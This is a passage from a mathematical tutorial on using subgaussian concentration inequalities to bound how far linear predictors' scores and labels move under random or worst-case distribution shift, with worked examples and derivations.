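# Concentration inequalities for analysing the robustness of linear predictors under distribution shift

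## What does it mean for a linear predictor to withstand distribution shift?

A linear predictor multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. For an input with d features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and weights w = (w₁, …, w_d), the result is the inner product ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, called the linear score, or score for short. In linear regression, the score is the prediction, such as the price of a house. In binary linear classification, the predicted label is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

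Training fits the predictor's weights to examples from a source distribution P. The predictor is then applied to inputs from a target distribution Q. The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that P and Q are the same, and distribution shift means that they differ. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists changes in time and place among the common causes.

Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a random quantity is far from its average. They suit linear predictors because a linear predictor's score is a sum, and the inequalities are strongest for sums of many independent terms. When an input shifts randomly, they limit how far the score can move, except with a small failure probability η.

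### One shift, four effects

Suppose a packing house grades tomatoes as ripe (+1) or unripe (−1) from three features: redness, softness and the brightness of the lamp over the conveyor belt, each measured relative to its usual value. Lamp brightness is a nuisance feature, an input coordinate that carries no information about the label, but training still gave it some weight, producing w = (2, 1, −1). Let P consist of four equally likely tomatoes. A brighter lamp is then installed, which adds δ = (0, 0, 1) to every input.

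| Tomato | Input x | True label | Score, old lamp | Score, new lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | (−0.5, 0, −0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Every score drops by 1, and two labels flip: B, which the grader had right, is now wrong, and C, which it had wrong, is now right. Accuracy stays at 75%, so an inspector who tracked only accuracy would see no change. The average hinge loss, however, improves. Hinge loss is a common training penalty equal to 1 minus the margin, or to zero once the margin reaches 1. The margin is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive exactly when the classification is correct. Under the old lamp the four margins are 2, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the average loss is 0.625. Under the new lamp the average loss is 0.5. A lamp only 0.4 brighter than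 the old one would flip no labels but would still lower the loss to 0.525. A lamp dimmer by 1 would flip only D, cutting accuracy to 50% and raising the loss to 1.

A guarantee can be about four different things, and each requires different information. A shift δ moves the score by ⟨w,x+δ⟩ − ⟨w,x⟩ = ⟨w,δ⟩, which does not depend on x, so bounding the movement requires only the weights and the shift. A guarantee about a label compares that movement with the margin of the particular input, which is why A keeps its label under the new lamp and B does not. Doubling all the weights would double every movement and every margin without flipping any more labels, so we cannot use a bound on the score's movement to draw conclusions about classification without knowing the margin.

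Accuracy is measured over a whole population of inputs. Out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on fresh data from Q) can fall far below in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on fresh data from P) only if many correctly classified inputs have margins small enough for the shift to overturn. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states its main theorem for one fixed input, with all the randomness in the shift, and extends the result to a population through a corollary about the share of inputs with small margins. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes classical bounds that don't consider individual inputs and instead limit the gap between the two accuracies to at most some distance between the two distributions. Controlling the average loss also requires a limit on how fast the loss grows, because a rare but very large change in the score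 counts as a single error in the accuracy but can dominate the average of an unbounded loss. Regression has no label to flip, so only the score and the average loss matter there.

### Kinds of shift

The new lamp causes an additive shift, which means it adds a vector δ to the input. Most of the theory treats δ as random with mean ν. Its central assumption is that the shift is independent, meaning that δ is drawn without any dependence on the weights. The noise on each coordinate may be normal or bounded, for example. Independence is plausible if someone replaces the lamp because it burned out, but it fails if a supplier picks the new lamp after studying the grader.

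That supplier produces a worst-case shift, in which an opponent who knows w chooses any δ up to a given size. For linear predictors the worst case has a closed form. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the most harmful shift moves each one by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the score changes by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁. In the tomato grader ‖w‖₁ is 4, so no shift below 0.125 per feature can flip any of the four labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this sum grows with the number of features even when ε does not, so many imperceptible changes can add up to one large change in the output. They tested this on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving every pixel by a quarter of its range against the correct label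 raised the error to 99%. If the limit applies to the length of δ instead, the shortest shift that reaches the decision boundary has length |⟨w,x⟩|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that small harmful shifts exist whenever |⟨w,x⟩| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

Covariate shift describes a change in the population rather than in individual inputs. The distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, the packing house might start buying from a farm with redder tomatoes, while a tomato with given measurements is as likely to be ripe as before. An additive shift is a covariate shift if it affects only nuisance features, which Sanyal and colleagues explicitly assume. If the new lamp also made tomatoes look redder, a measured redness of 0.5 would belong to a greener tomato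 than before, so the relation between input and label would have changed.

Covariate shift is also a weaker assumption than it sounds. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) put the source inputs on the odd multiples of a tiny step ξ, all with label 0, and the target inputs on the even multiples, all with label 1. No point changes its label, so covariate shift holds, and any threshold on the line splits the two sets of inputs in almost the same proportions. Yet the best threshold for the source is wrong on at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the target. Useful bounds for covariate shift therefore also require P to give some weight to every region where Q does.

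The last kind is a change in the relation between input and label, often called concept shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists it alongside covariate shift and label shift. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that changing those proportions generally changes the probability of a label given the input, so label shift also involves a change in the relation between input and label.

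### Why no bound on inputs alone covers a changed relation

If the packing house gets a new customer who makes chutney and wants the green tomatoes, the labels +1 and −1 swap. The tomatoes, the lamp and the scores stay the same, but every margin changes sign, and accuracy under the old lamp falls from 75% to 25%. Any bound computed only from the inputs and the weights is the same in both cases. To be valid in both, it can guarantee at most 25% accuracy, which is too weak to be useful for the original customer.

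*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple mathematical example of how making source and target inputs match can destroy the information that distinguishes them. The source inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, the target inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, and one classifier labels both correctly. A transformation then shifts both intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1. The two input distributions are now identical, so every measure of distance between them is zero, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any classifier of the transformed inputs is therefore right for one distribution and wrong for the other at each point, so its source and target errors always add up to exactly 1.

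A bound can cover such a change only if it includes a term for it. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the target loss is at most the source loss plus a multiple of the covariate shift and a multiple of the concept shift, provided the predictor and the loss change at a limited rate. In the chutney example, the covariate term can be zero, in which case the concept term accounts for the whole increase in loss. Estimating the concept term requires labelled examples from the target, which are often unavailable.

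How much this matters depends on the field. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, drawn from tables of US census and traffic data, on which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of the pairs, a changed relation between the inputs and the label accounted for more than half of the fall. They suspect that missing variables are the cause. An income classifier trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 points once they added a census variable on the ability to speak English. They expect less of this for images, because people assign the labels by looking at the same pixels the model receives. In newer work on tabular data, Chen and Xia studied a contest to predict the stability of enzymes from unfamiliar families, in which thousands of entrants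 had struggled. They also attributed the failure mainly to a change in this relation from one family to another. A bound on the score is still correct in all these cases, but it accounts for less than half of the loss in performance.

### Why a random shift is milder than the worst case

A concentration inequality puts an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity lands more than a given distance from its mean, and the limit shrinks as the distance grows. The oldest, Chebyshev's inequality, needs only the variance. It shows that a quantity lies five or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1 in 25. *Exploring the toolkit of Jean Bourgain* (2020) explains that the true probability is often far smaller when the quantity depends on many independent sources of randomness. For a sum of independent fair ±1 terms, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of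 a deviation that large below 1 in 100,000.

This happens because random shifts across many features largely cancel. Take a predictor with 10,000 features and weights of +1 or −1, and let each feature independently shift up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The worst case moves the score by 100, but it requires every shift to match the sign of its weight. Typically, nearly half the shifts raise the score and the rest lower it. The variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of the net change is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and a typical change is on the order of 1. With three features, there is little cancellation. If each tomato feature shifts up or down by 0.1 at random, one draw in eight produces the most harmful combination of signs.

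*Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) quotes the mathematician Michel Talagrand's summary that a variable depending smoothly on many independent variables, "but not too much on any of them", is "essentially constant". Both the independence and the limit on each variable's influence matter for a linear predictor. If one weight dwarfs the rest, the score follows a single feature, and the other features can't offset its changes. If all 10,000 features are pixels under the same lamp, they brighten together, so they aren't independent.

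Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, with high probability, a shift in a completely random direction must be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest worst-case shift to flip a linear classifier's label, where d is the number of features. In an example with 2,500 features, computed in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the random shift must be at least 15 times as long. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also implies that an opponent who can choose any shift within a random subspace of 1% of the dimensions needs one only about ten times the minimum length, however large d is. Passing a test with random noise is therefore poor evidence of safety against a chosen shift. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that stability under random noise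 typically coexists with weakness against chosen shifts, and can hide it.

### The three parts of a shifted score

Cancellation applies only to the part of the shift that varies around its mean. Adding and subtracting the mean ν separates the two:

⟨w,x+δ⟩ = ⟨w,x⟩ + ⟨w,ν⟩ + ⟨w,δ−ν⟩.

The first term is the original score. The second is the systematic displacement, which is the same for every input and every draw of δ. The third is the fluctuation, which is random with mean zero and is the only term that a concentration inequality bounds. Tomato B has an original score of 0.5. If the new lamp is brighter by 1 on average and flickers by up to 0.2 either way, the displacement is −1 and the fluctuation is at most 0.2 in size. The tomato's new score is then between −0.7 and −0.3, so the grader always rejects it.

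With many features, the displacement can exceed the fluctuation even when it is too small to notice in any single feature. In the example with 10,000 features and random shifts of ±0.01, suppose each feature also gets a constant push of 0.001 against the sign of its weight. Each push is a tenth of the noise in its feature, but all the pushes lower the score, so together they displace it by −10 while the fluctuation is still about 1. If the signs of the pushes were random and independent of the weights, the displacement would typically be about 0.1. Miller and colleagues rely on this in a model where the direction of the mean shift is random and independent of the weights, so its effect fades like 1/√d. Their result can fail if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifiers.

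The displacement can be computed from w and ν alone. Bounding the fluctuation also requires an assumption about how often δ falls far from its mean. The usual assumption is that the deviations are subgaussian, which means roughly that large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution.

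## What is a subgaussian variable, and what does its variance proxy control?

The exact definition of "subgaussian" compares moment generating functions (MGFs). The MGF of a random variable X is the function λ ↦ E[exp(λX)], where E denotes the average and λ is any real number. The exponential gives large values far more weight than small ones. With λ = 1, a value of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as an equally likely value of 0, and the ratio grows with λ. If the MGF stays small even for large λ, X rarely takes large values.

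A normal variable with mean zero and variance σ² has an MGF of exactly exp(λ²σ²/2), and the definition uses this as its yardstick. A random variable X is subgaussian if there is a number σ² such that

E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ.

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) call such a σ² a variance proxy. Any larger number is also a variance proxy for the same variable, but a smaller proxy gives a stronger bound.

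Because the definition subtracts the mean, the variance proxy of a shifted score controls only the fluctuation ⟨w,δ−ν⟩.

### From the MGF to a tail bound

The simplest tail bound is Markov's inequality. If Y is never negative, then P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a for every a > 0. For example, at most a tenth of households can earn ten times the average income or more, because otherwise those households alone would push the average above itself. Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to the squared deviation (X − E[X])². The Chernoff bound applies it to an exponential instead, in four steps:

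1. Fix λ > 0. The exponential function is increasing, so X − E[X] ≥ t exactly when exp(λ(X − E[X])) ≥ exp(λt).
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this event is at most exp(−λt) · E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))].
3. Since X is subgaussian, this is at most exp(λ²σ²/2 − λt).
4. The bound holds for every λ > 0, so we can pick the λ that makes it smallest. The derivative of the exponent is λσ² − t, which is zero at λ = t/σ². There the exponent equals t²/(2σ²) − t²/σ² = −t²/(2σ²).

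The result is

P(X − E[X] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

The same argument applied to −X bounds the probability of an equally large downward deviation. Adding the two bounds shows that the probability of a deviation in either direction is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

Users of such a bound often choose an acceptable failure probability η first, then work out how large a deviation to allow for. Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for t gives t = σ√(2 ln(1/η)). This allowance grows only as the square root of ln(1/η), so a much smaller failure probability requires only a modestly larger allowance. With σ = 1, the allowance is 3.03 for a failure probability of 1% and 5.26 for one in a million. For a variable with variance 1, Chebyshev's inequality gives allowances of 10 and 1,000.

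By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, but the error in this approximation can be far larger than a small tail probability. Vershynin (2025, 2nd ed.) illustrates this in *High-Dimensional Probability* with the probability that at least three quarters of N fair coin tosses land heads. Chebyshev's inequality gives at most 4/N. The normal approximation suggests something close to exp(−N/8), but its error can be of the order of 1/√N. For 200 tosses, that is an error of up to several percentage points, while the probability itself is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The Chernoff argument proves the bound exp(−N/8) for every N.

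### Why the Euclidean norm of the weights matters

The MGF is also convenient because the MGF of a sum of independent variables is the product of their MGFs. If X₁ and X₂ are independent, then so are exp(λX₁) and exp(λX₂), and the average of their product, exp(λ(X₁ + X₂)), is the product of their averages.

Now take independent variables X₁, …, X_d with mean zero and variance proxies σ₁², …, σ_d², and give them weights w₁, …, w_d. Using λwᵢ in place of λ in the definition shows that wᵢXᵢ has an MGF of at most exp(λ²wᵢ²σᵢ²/2). Multiplying the d bounds adds up their exponents, so

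E[exp(λ(w₁X₁ + … + w_dX_d))] ≤ exp(λ²(w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d²)/2).

The weighted sum is therefore subgaussian with proxy w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d². If every feature has the same proxy σ², the sum's proxy is σ²‖w‖², so for a given σ², the bound on the score's fluctuation depends on the weights only through their Euclidean length.

In the earlier example, each of the 10,000 weights is +1 or −1, so ‖w‖ is 100. Each feature shifts randomly by ±0.01, which is a scaled-down version of the fair coin discussed below and has a proxy of 0.01². The proxy of the score's movement is then 0.01² × 100² = 1, which agrees with its standard deviation of 1.

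The worst case depends on ‖w‖₁ instead, and the two norms can rank predictors differently. Suppose one predictor has 10,000 weights of 0.01 and another has a single nonzero weight of 100. Both have ‖w‖₁ = 100, so an opponent who may move each feature by ε can shift either output by at most 100ε. But ‖w‖ is 1 for the first predictor and 100 for the second, so under independent noise the second predictor's output fluctuates 100 times as much.

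Independence is essential here. If a flickering lamp moves every feature by the same random amount X, the score moves by (w₁ + … + w_d)X, which has proxy σ²(w₁ + … + w_d)². For 10,000 weights of +1 and flickers of ±0.01, this proxy is 10,000, compared with 1 if the flickers were independent. A weaker rule holds however the features depend on one another. In an exercise, Vershynin asks readers to prove that the square root of the smallest proxy obeys the triangle inequality, which makes (|w₁|σ₁ + … + |w_d|σ_d)² a valid proxy for the weighted sum. With equal σᵢ this is σ²‖w‖₁², so if we know nothing about the dependence, the proxy is governed by the same norm as the worst case.

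### Subgaussian vectors

A random vector δ with mean ν is a subgaussian vector with variance proxy σ² if, for every unit vector u, the projection ⟨u,δ−ν⟩ is subgaussian with proxy σ². This condition suits linear functions because any nonzero weight vector is its length times a unit vector, w = ‖w‖u, so the fluctuation ⟨w,δ−ν⟩ has proxy σ²‖w‖², the same as under independence. The condition restricts every direction, including each single feature, but doesn't require the features to be independent.

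If the coordinates of a random vector are independent and subgaussian, each with variance proxy σ², then its projection onto any unit vector u is also subgaussian. By the sum rule, the projection has variance proxy σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = σ².

A random shift can be subgaussian even if its coordinates aren't independent. For example, a shift of fixed length r in a uniformly random direction has dependent coordinates, because their squares must add up to r². For r = 1, Vershynin nevertheless proves that its projection on any fixed unit vector reaches t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²d/2), so the shift is subgaussian with a variance proxy of order 1/d. A shift of length r thus typically moves the score by about ‖w‖r/√d, while a shift of the same length along w moves it by ‖w‖r. This accounts for the factor of √d that Fawzi and colleagues found.

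If the noise is normal but correlated across pixels, its projection on any unit vector u is also normal, so the vector's variance proxy is the largest variance the noise has in any direction. Mild correlations between neighbouring pixels raise the proxy a little. If all the noise comes from changes in the brightness of a lamp that affects every pixel equally, the proxy is d times what it would be for independent noise with the same variance per pixel.

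Some shifts have modest variance in every direction but a very large proxy. Suppose a fault adds 100 to one of 10,000 features, chosen at random. Each feature then has a variance of about 100²/10,000 = 1, the same as standard normal noise. But it moves by 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, so the tail bound exp(−100²/(2σ²)) must be at least 1/10,000, which requires σ² to be at least about 540. Vershynin warns that this type of distribution is technically subgaussian, like any distribution with finitely many values, but its proxy grows roughly in proportion to d/log d, so calling it subgaussian is of little practical use.

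### Bounded variables and Hoeffding's lemma

These results require a variance proxy, but often we know only the range of a disturbance. Hoeffding's lemma shows that if X always lies between a and b, then it is subgaussian with variance proxy (b−a)²/4. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives a short proof.

Subtracting the mean changes neither the width of the range nor the conclusion, so assume E[X] = 0. Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the MGF, ln E[exp(λX)]. Then ψ(0) = ln 1 = 0, and the slope ψ′(0) equals E[X], which is also 0. The second derivative turns out to be a variance:

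ψ″(λ) = E[X² exp(λX)]/E[exp(λX)] − (E[X exp(λX)]/E[exp(λX)])².

The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance X would have if we multiplied the probability of each value x by exp(λx) and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The reweighted variable still lies in [a,b], so it is always within (b−a)/2 of the midpoint. Variance is at most the average squared distance from any fixed point, so ψ″(λ) ≤ (b−a)²/4 for every λ. Integrating twice from zero gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b−a)²/8, which is the subgaussian inequality with σ² = (b−a)²/4.

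The lamp that flickers by up to 0.2 either way therefore has a variance proxy of 0.4²/4 = 0.04, however the flicker is distributed within that range. Combining the lemma with the sum rule and the Chernoff bound gives Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent bounded variables.

No smaller multiple of (b−a)² would work for all bounded variables, because the lemma's proxy is already the smallest that works for a fair ±1 coin. For other variables, the lemma's proxy can be larger than necessary. A disturbance that is zero 99% of the time, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, has a variance of 0.01, but the lemma gives it the same proxy of 1 as the coin. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses a variable of this kind to motivate Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the range and the variance.

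### Why the variance never exceeds the proxy

In all the examples so far, the proxy is at least as large as the variance. To see why this must be so, write Y = X − E[X] and expand both sides of the subgaussian inequality for small λ:

E[exp(λY)] = 1 + λ²Var(X)/2 + smaller terms,

exp(λ²σ²/2) = 1 + λ²σ²/2 + smaller terms.

The left side has no linear term in λ because Y has mean zero. Subtracting 1 from both sides, dividing by λ²/2 and letting λ tend to zero gives Var(X) ≤ σ².

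An exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science* makes this rigorous without having to control the smaller terms. For every real s, 2 + s² ≤ exp(s) + exp(−s). Put s = λY and take averages. The left side becomes 2 + λ²Var(X), and the right side is the sum of the MGF at λ and at −λ, which is at most 2 exp(λ²σ²/2). Rearranging gives

Var(X) ≤ (2/λ²)(exp(λ²σ²/2) − 1),

and the right side tends to σ² as λ goes to zero.

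This gives a simple check on any claimed proxy. If a shift's measured variance in some direction is clearly larger than the σ² in a bound, the bound's assumption is false. Passing the check proves little, because the variance determines the MGF only near λ = 0, while the subgaussian condition must hold for every λ. For example, the fault that hits one feature in 10,000 has a variance of about 1 but no valid proxy below about 540.

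### Which distributions qualify

| Distribution | MGF after subtracting the mean | Variance | Smallest variance proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance s² | exp(λ²s²/2) | s² | s² |
| Fair coin with values ±1 | (exp(λ) + exp(−λ))/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | (exp(λ) − exp(−λ))/(2λ) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | exp(−λ)/(1 − λ) for λ < 1, infinite for λ ≥ 1 | 1 | none |
| Power law with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1 | infinite for every λ > 0 | 3/4 | none |

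For the coin, the MGF is the sum of λ²ᵏ/(2k)! over k = 0, 1, 2, …, and exp(λ²/2) is the sum of λ²ᵏ/(2ᵏk!) over the same k. Since (2k)! is at least 2ᵏk!, each term of the MGF is at most the matching term of exp(λ²/2), so the MGF is at most exp(λ²/2). The same argument works for the uniform distribution, whose MGF has terms λ²ᵏ/(2k+1)!. These are at most the matching terms of exp(λ²/6), which are λ²ᵏ/(6ᵏk!). So 1/3 is a valid proxy, and it is the smallest because it equals the variance. Hoeffding's lemma uses only the bounds on the noise and gives a proxy of 1, which is three times as large.

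The exponential distribution has density exp(−x), and when λ is at least 1, the product exp(λx)exp(−x) doesn't shrink as x grows. The average of exp(λx) is then infinite, so no σ² can satisfy the definition. An exponential variable is at least ten standard deviations above its mean with probability exp(−11), about 1.7 in 100,000, compared with less than 10⁻²³ for a normal variable. For a power law, the average is infinite for every positive λ, because exp(λx) eventually outgrows every power of x. Both distributions in the table have a finite variance, so Chebyshev's inequality still applies to them.

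Squaring a variable can also take it out of the subgaussian class. *Mathematics of Data Science* calculates that if X is standard normal, the MGF of X² is infinite for λ ≥ 1/2. The square is subexponential, so its tails decay like exp(−ct) rather than exp(−ct²). In regression, the score may therefore have subgaussian fluctuations under a shift while the squared error has heavier tails.

### Equivalent definitions with different constants

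Many papers define subgaussian variables without using the MGF. Vershynin gives four conditions on a variable X with mean zero:

- Tails: P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K₁²) for every t ≥ 0.
- Moments: (E[|X|ᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ K₂√p for every p ≥ 1.
- MGF of the square: E[exp(X²/K₃²)] ≤ 2.
- MGF: E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(K₄²λ²) for every real λ.

If X satisfies one of the four conditions for some finite K, it satisfies all four, and the best constants differ by at most a fixed factor. Integrating the tail bound gives the moment bounds. Substituting these into the power series of the exponential bounds the MGF of X², and Markov's inequality then gives a tail bound again. The smallest valid K₃ is called the ψ₂ norm, or subgaussian norm, of X.

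Each step can make the constant worse. Going once around this loop with the constants in Vershynin's proof replaces K₁ with a value 9.9 times as large, although X hasn't changed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* goes directly from the tail bound with proxy σ² to the MGF and obtains a proxy of 8σ². For a deviation of 5σ, this raises the one-sided bound from about 4 in a million to 21%. Such losses don't matter to a theorem about how a quantity grows with the number of features, but they can make a numerical guarantee useless.

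Putting σ from one paper into another's formula is worse, because the resulting bound can be false rather than just weak. A variable with ψ₂ norm K deviates from zero by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/K²). The standard normal distribution has a variance proxy of 1 and a ψ₂ norm of √(8/3), about 1.63. Someone who mistakenly used K = 1 would conclude that a standard normal variable deviates from zero by 3 or more with probability at most 0.00025, when the true probability is 0.0027, about 11 times as high.

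No single factor converts the ψ₂ norm exactly into the square root of the smallest variance proxy. *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter* (Leskelä and Zhukov, 2025) proved that this square root lies between √(3/8) ≈ 0.61 and √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 times the ψ₂ norm. The normal distribution attains the lower limit and the fair coin the upper one, so two variables with the same smallest proxy can have different ψ₂ norms. The smallest factor that gives a valid proxy for every distribution is therefore 0.83. Earlier texts used factors as high as 2.83, which makes the exponent in the Chernoff bound about 11.5 times smaller than 0.83 does, because the bound squares σ.

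The name "ψ₂ norm" is ambiguous. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) mentions an alternative definition, the largest value of (E[|X|ᵖ])^(1/p)/√p over all p ≥ 1, which gives the standard normal a norm of about 0.80 instead of 1.63.

Another problem is that the parameters in tail-based definitions don't obey the sum rule. *On Talagrand's Convexity Conjecture* (2026) calls a random vector κ-subgaussian if its projection on every unit vector reaches size t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2κ²)). This has the same form as the two-sided Chernoff bound, with κ² in place of the variance proxy. But a fair ±1 coin, as a one-dimensional vector, satisfies it with κ² = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72, which is less than the coin's variance. Adding these values for 10,000 independent coins gives 7,213, which would imply that the sum reaches 400 in size with probability at most 3.1 in 100,000.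 The actual probability is more than twice that. Before using a published σ in the sum rule, one should therefore check that it comes from the MGF condition, including the factor of 1/2 in the exponent, which Vershynin's fourth condition omits.

### From tail probabilities to average losses

A variance proxy also limits averages, including the average loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The squared error and the hinge loss are both convex functions of the score. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp One-Dimensional Sub-Gaussian Comparison in Convex Order*, proved that if X has mean zero and variance proxy σ², then for every convex function f,

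E[f(X)] ≤ E[f(cσG)],

where G is a standard normal variable and c = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. To bound an average convex loss, one can therefore replace the unknown fluctuation with normal noise about 25% larger than σ. No smaller constant works for all convex functions, as the fair coin and the absolute value show. An earlier theorem of van Handel (2025), in *On the subgaussian comparison theorem*, covers subgaussian vectors, with a constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. It applies to convex functions of the whole shift, such as the largest change in score among several predictors. The error rate is not an average of a convex function, since a label is either right or wrong, so for that one still needs the tail bound.

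For tomato A, the brighter lamp left a margin of 1, where the hinge loss is zero. If the lamp also flickers by up to 0.2 around its new average, the margin has a variance proxy of σ² = 0.04. Zhang's inequality limits the average hinge loss to σ/2 = 0.1. A lamp that is 0.2 brighter half the time and 0.2 dimmer the other half produces exactly that loss.

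## How far does a random shift of the input move a linear score?

A random shift flips a correct label only if it lowers the margin to zero or below. Let x be an input with true label y that the predictor classifies correctly with margin r = y⟨w,x⟩ > 0, and let the input then shift by a random vector δ with mean ν. The basic stability theorem for independent shifts bounds the probability of a flip by

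exp(−(r + y⟨w,ν⟩)²/(2σ²‖w‖²)), provided that r + y⟨w,ν⟩ is positive.

The proof takes five steps, and four of them need an assumption.

1. The shift must leave the true label unchanged. The new margin is then y⟨w,x+δ⟩ = r + y⟨w,ν⟩ + y⟨w,δ−ν⟩.
2. The new margin is zero or less exactly when −y⟨w,δ−ν⟩ ≥ r + y⟨w,ν⟩. The right-hand side is the margin that remains after the systematic displacement.
3. The shift must be independent of the weights, the input and the label. We can then treat w, x and y as fixed without changing the distribution of δ.
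4. The shift must be a subgaussian vector with variance proxy σ². Its projection on the fixed vector −yw then has proxy σ²‖w‖².
5. The remaining margin must be positive. The Chernoff bound with t = r + y⟨w,ν⟩ then gives the result.

Step 3 is the easiest to overlook, because a shift can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the weights. Suppose the signs of the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and an opponent moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Without reference to the weights, the entries of δ are independent and equally likely to be ε or −ε, so δ satisfies the assumption in step 4 with proxy ε². But it always lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. It is less serious if the shift depends on the input. If a camera's noise grows with the brightness of the scene, the theorem still holds for each scene with that scene's ν and σ².

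If the features shift independently and feature i has its own proxy σᵢ², then w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d² can replace σ²‖w‖² in the bound. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of features. Dividing the numerator and denominator by ‖w‖² shows that the bound depends on how large (r + y⟨w,ν⟩)/‖w‖, the distance from the displaced input x + ν to the decision boundary, is relative to σ.

Solving for r gives the margin an input needs in order to keep its label with probability at least 1 − η:

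r ≥ −y⟨w,ν⟩ + σ‖w‖√(2 ln(1/η)).

In regression, the two-sided version says that the prediction moves by ⟨w,ν⟩, give or take σ‖w‖√(2 ln(2/η)), with probability at least 1 − η.

### A worked example

A predictor with 10,000 features and weights of +0.01 or −0.01 has ‖w‖ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 100. Suppose an input has label +1 and margin 0.5, and each feature independently shifts by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Then ν = 0 and σ = 0.1, and the predicted label flips with probability at most exp(−0.5²/0.02) = exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The probability is this small even though the shift has length 10, which is 20 times the input's distance from the decision boundary.

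| Shift of each feature | Change in the score | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 by coin toss | standard deviation 0.1 | flips with probability at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 against the sign of its weight | −10 | flips |
| 0.01 against the sign of its weight | −1 | flips |
| ±0.01 by coin toss | standard deviation 0.01 | practically never flips |

The worst-case shift of the same size moves the score by 0.1‖w‖₁ = 10, a hundred times the standard deviation of the change under the random shift. This ratio, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖, is at most √d, with equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. When an opponent chooses the shift, the input is safe only if no feature can move by 0.005 or more.

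Adding a bias of 0.01 per feature to the coin-toss shift, against the signs of the weights, lowers the average margin from 0.5 to −0.5. The stability theorem then no longer applies, and the same inequality applied in the other direction shows that the label almost certainly flips. Detecting the bias in a single feature takes about 400 shifted inputs, enough to put the feature's average shift two standard errors from zero. The bias in the score is ten times the noise, so comparing a single input's scores before and after the shift is enough to detect it.

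### From one input to a population

Averaging the theorem over many inputs gives a bound on accuracy. Suppose ν = 0 and 3% of inputs are classified correctly with margins below 0.5. In the worst case, all of these labels flip. Each of the other correct labels flips with probability at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, so expected accuracy falls by at most slightly more than 3 percentage points.

This calculation is valid whether each input gets its own shift or all inputs share one, but the risks differ. With separate shifts, the proportion of flipped labels in a large population stays close to its average. A shared shift, such as a new lamp, can flip many labels at once, so an average proportion of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ could mean no flips under most shifts and very many under a few. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a shared shift flips the labels of at least 1% of the inputs with margins of 0.5 or more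 is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶/0.01, or 0.037%.

The bound on accuracy depends on how the margins are distributed, and two predictors with the same accuracy can have very different margins. We need a model of the inputs to say more about the bound.

### Accuracy on a line

Miller and colleagues analysed a model in which the accuracy of every linear classifier has an exact formula. Under the source distribution P, the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the inputs with label y are normal with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. The target distribution Q has the same form with two changes:

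- The class mean μ becomes μ′ = αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random vector, uniform on the sphere of radius 1.
- The standard deviation σ becomes γσ.

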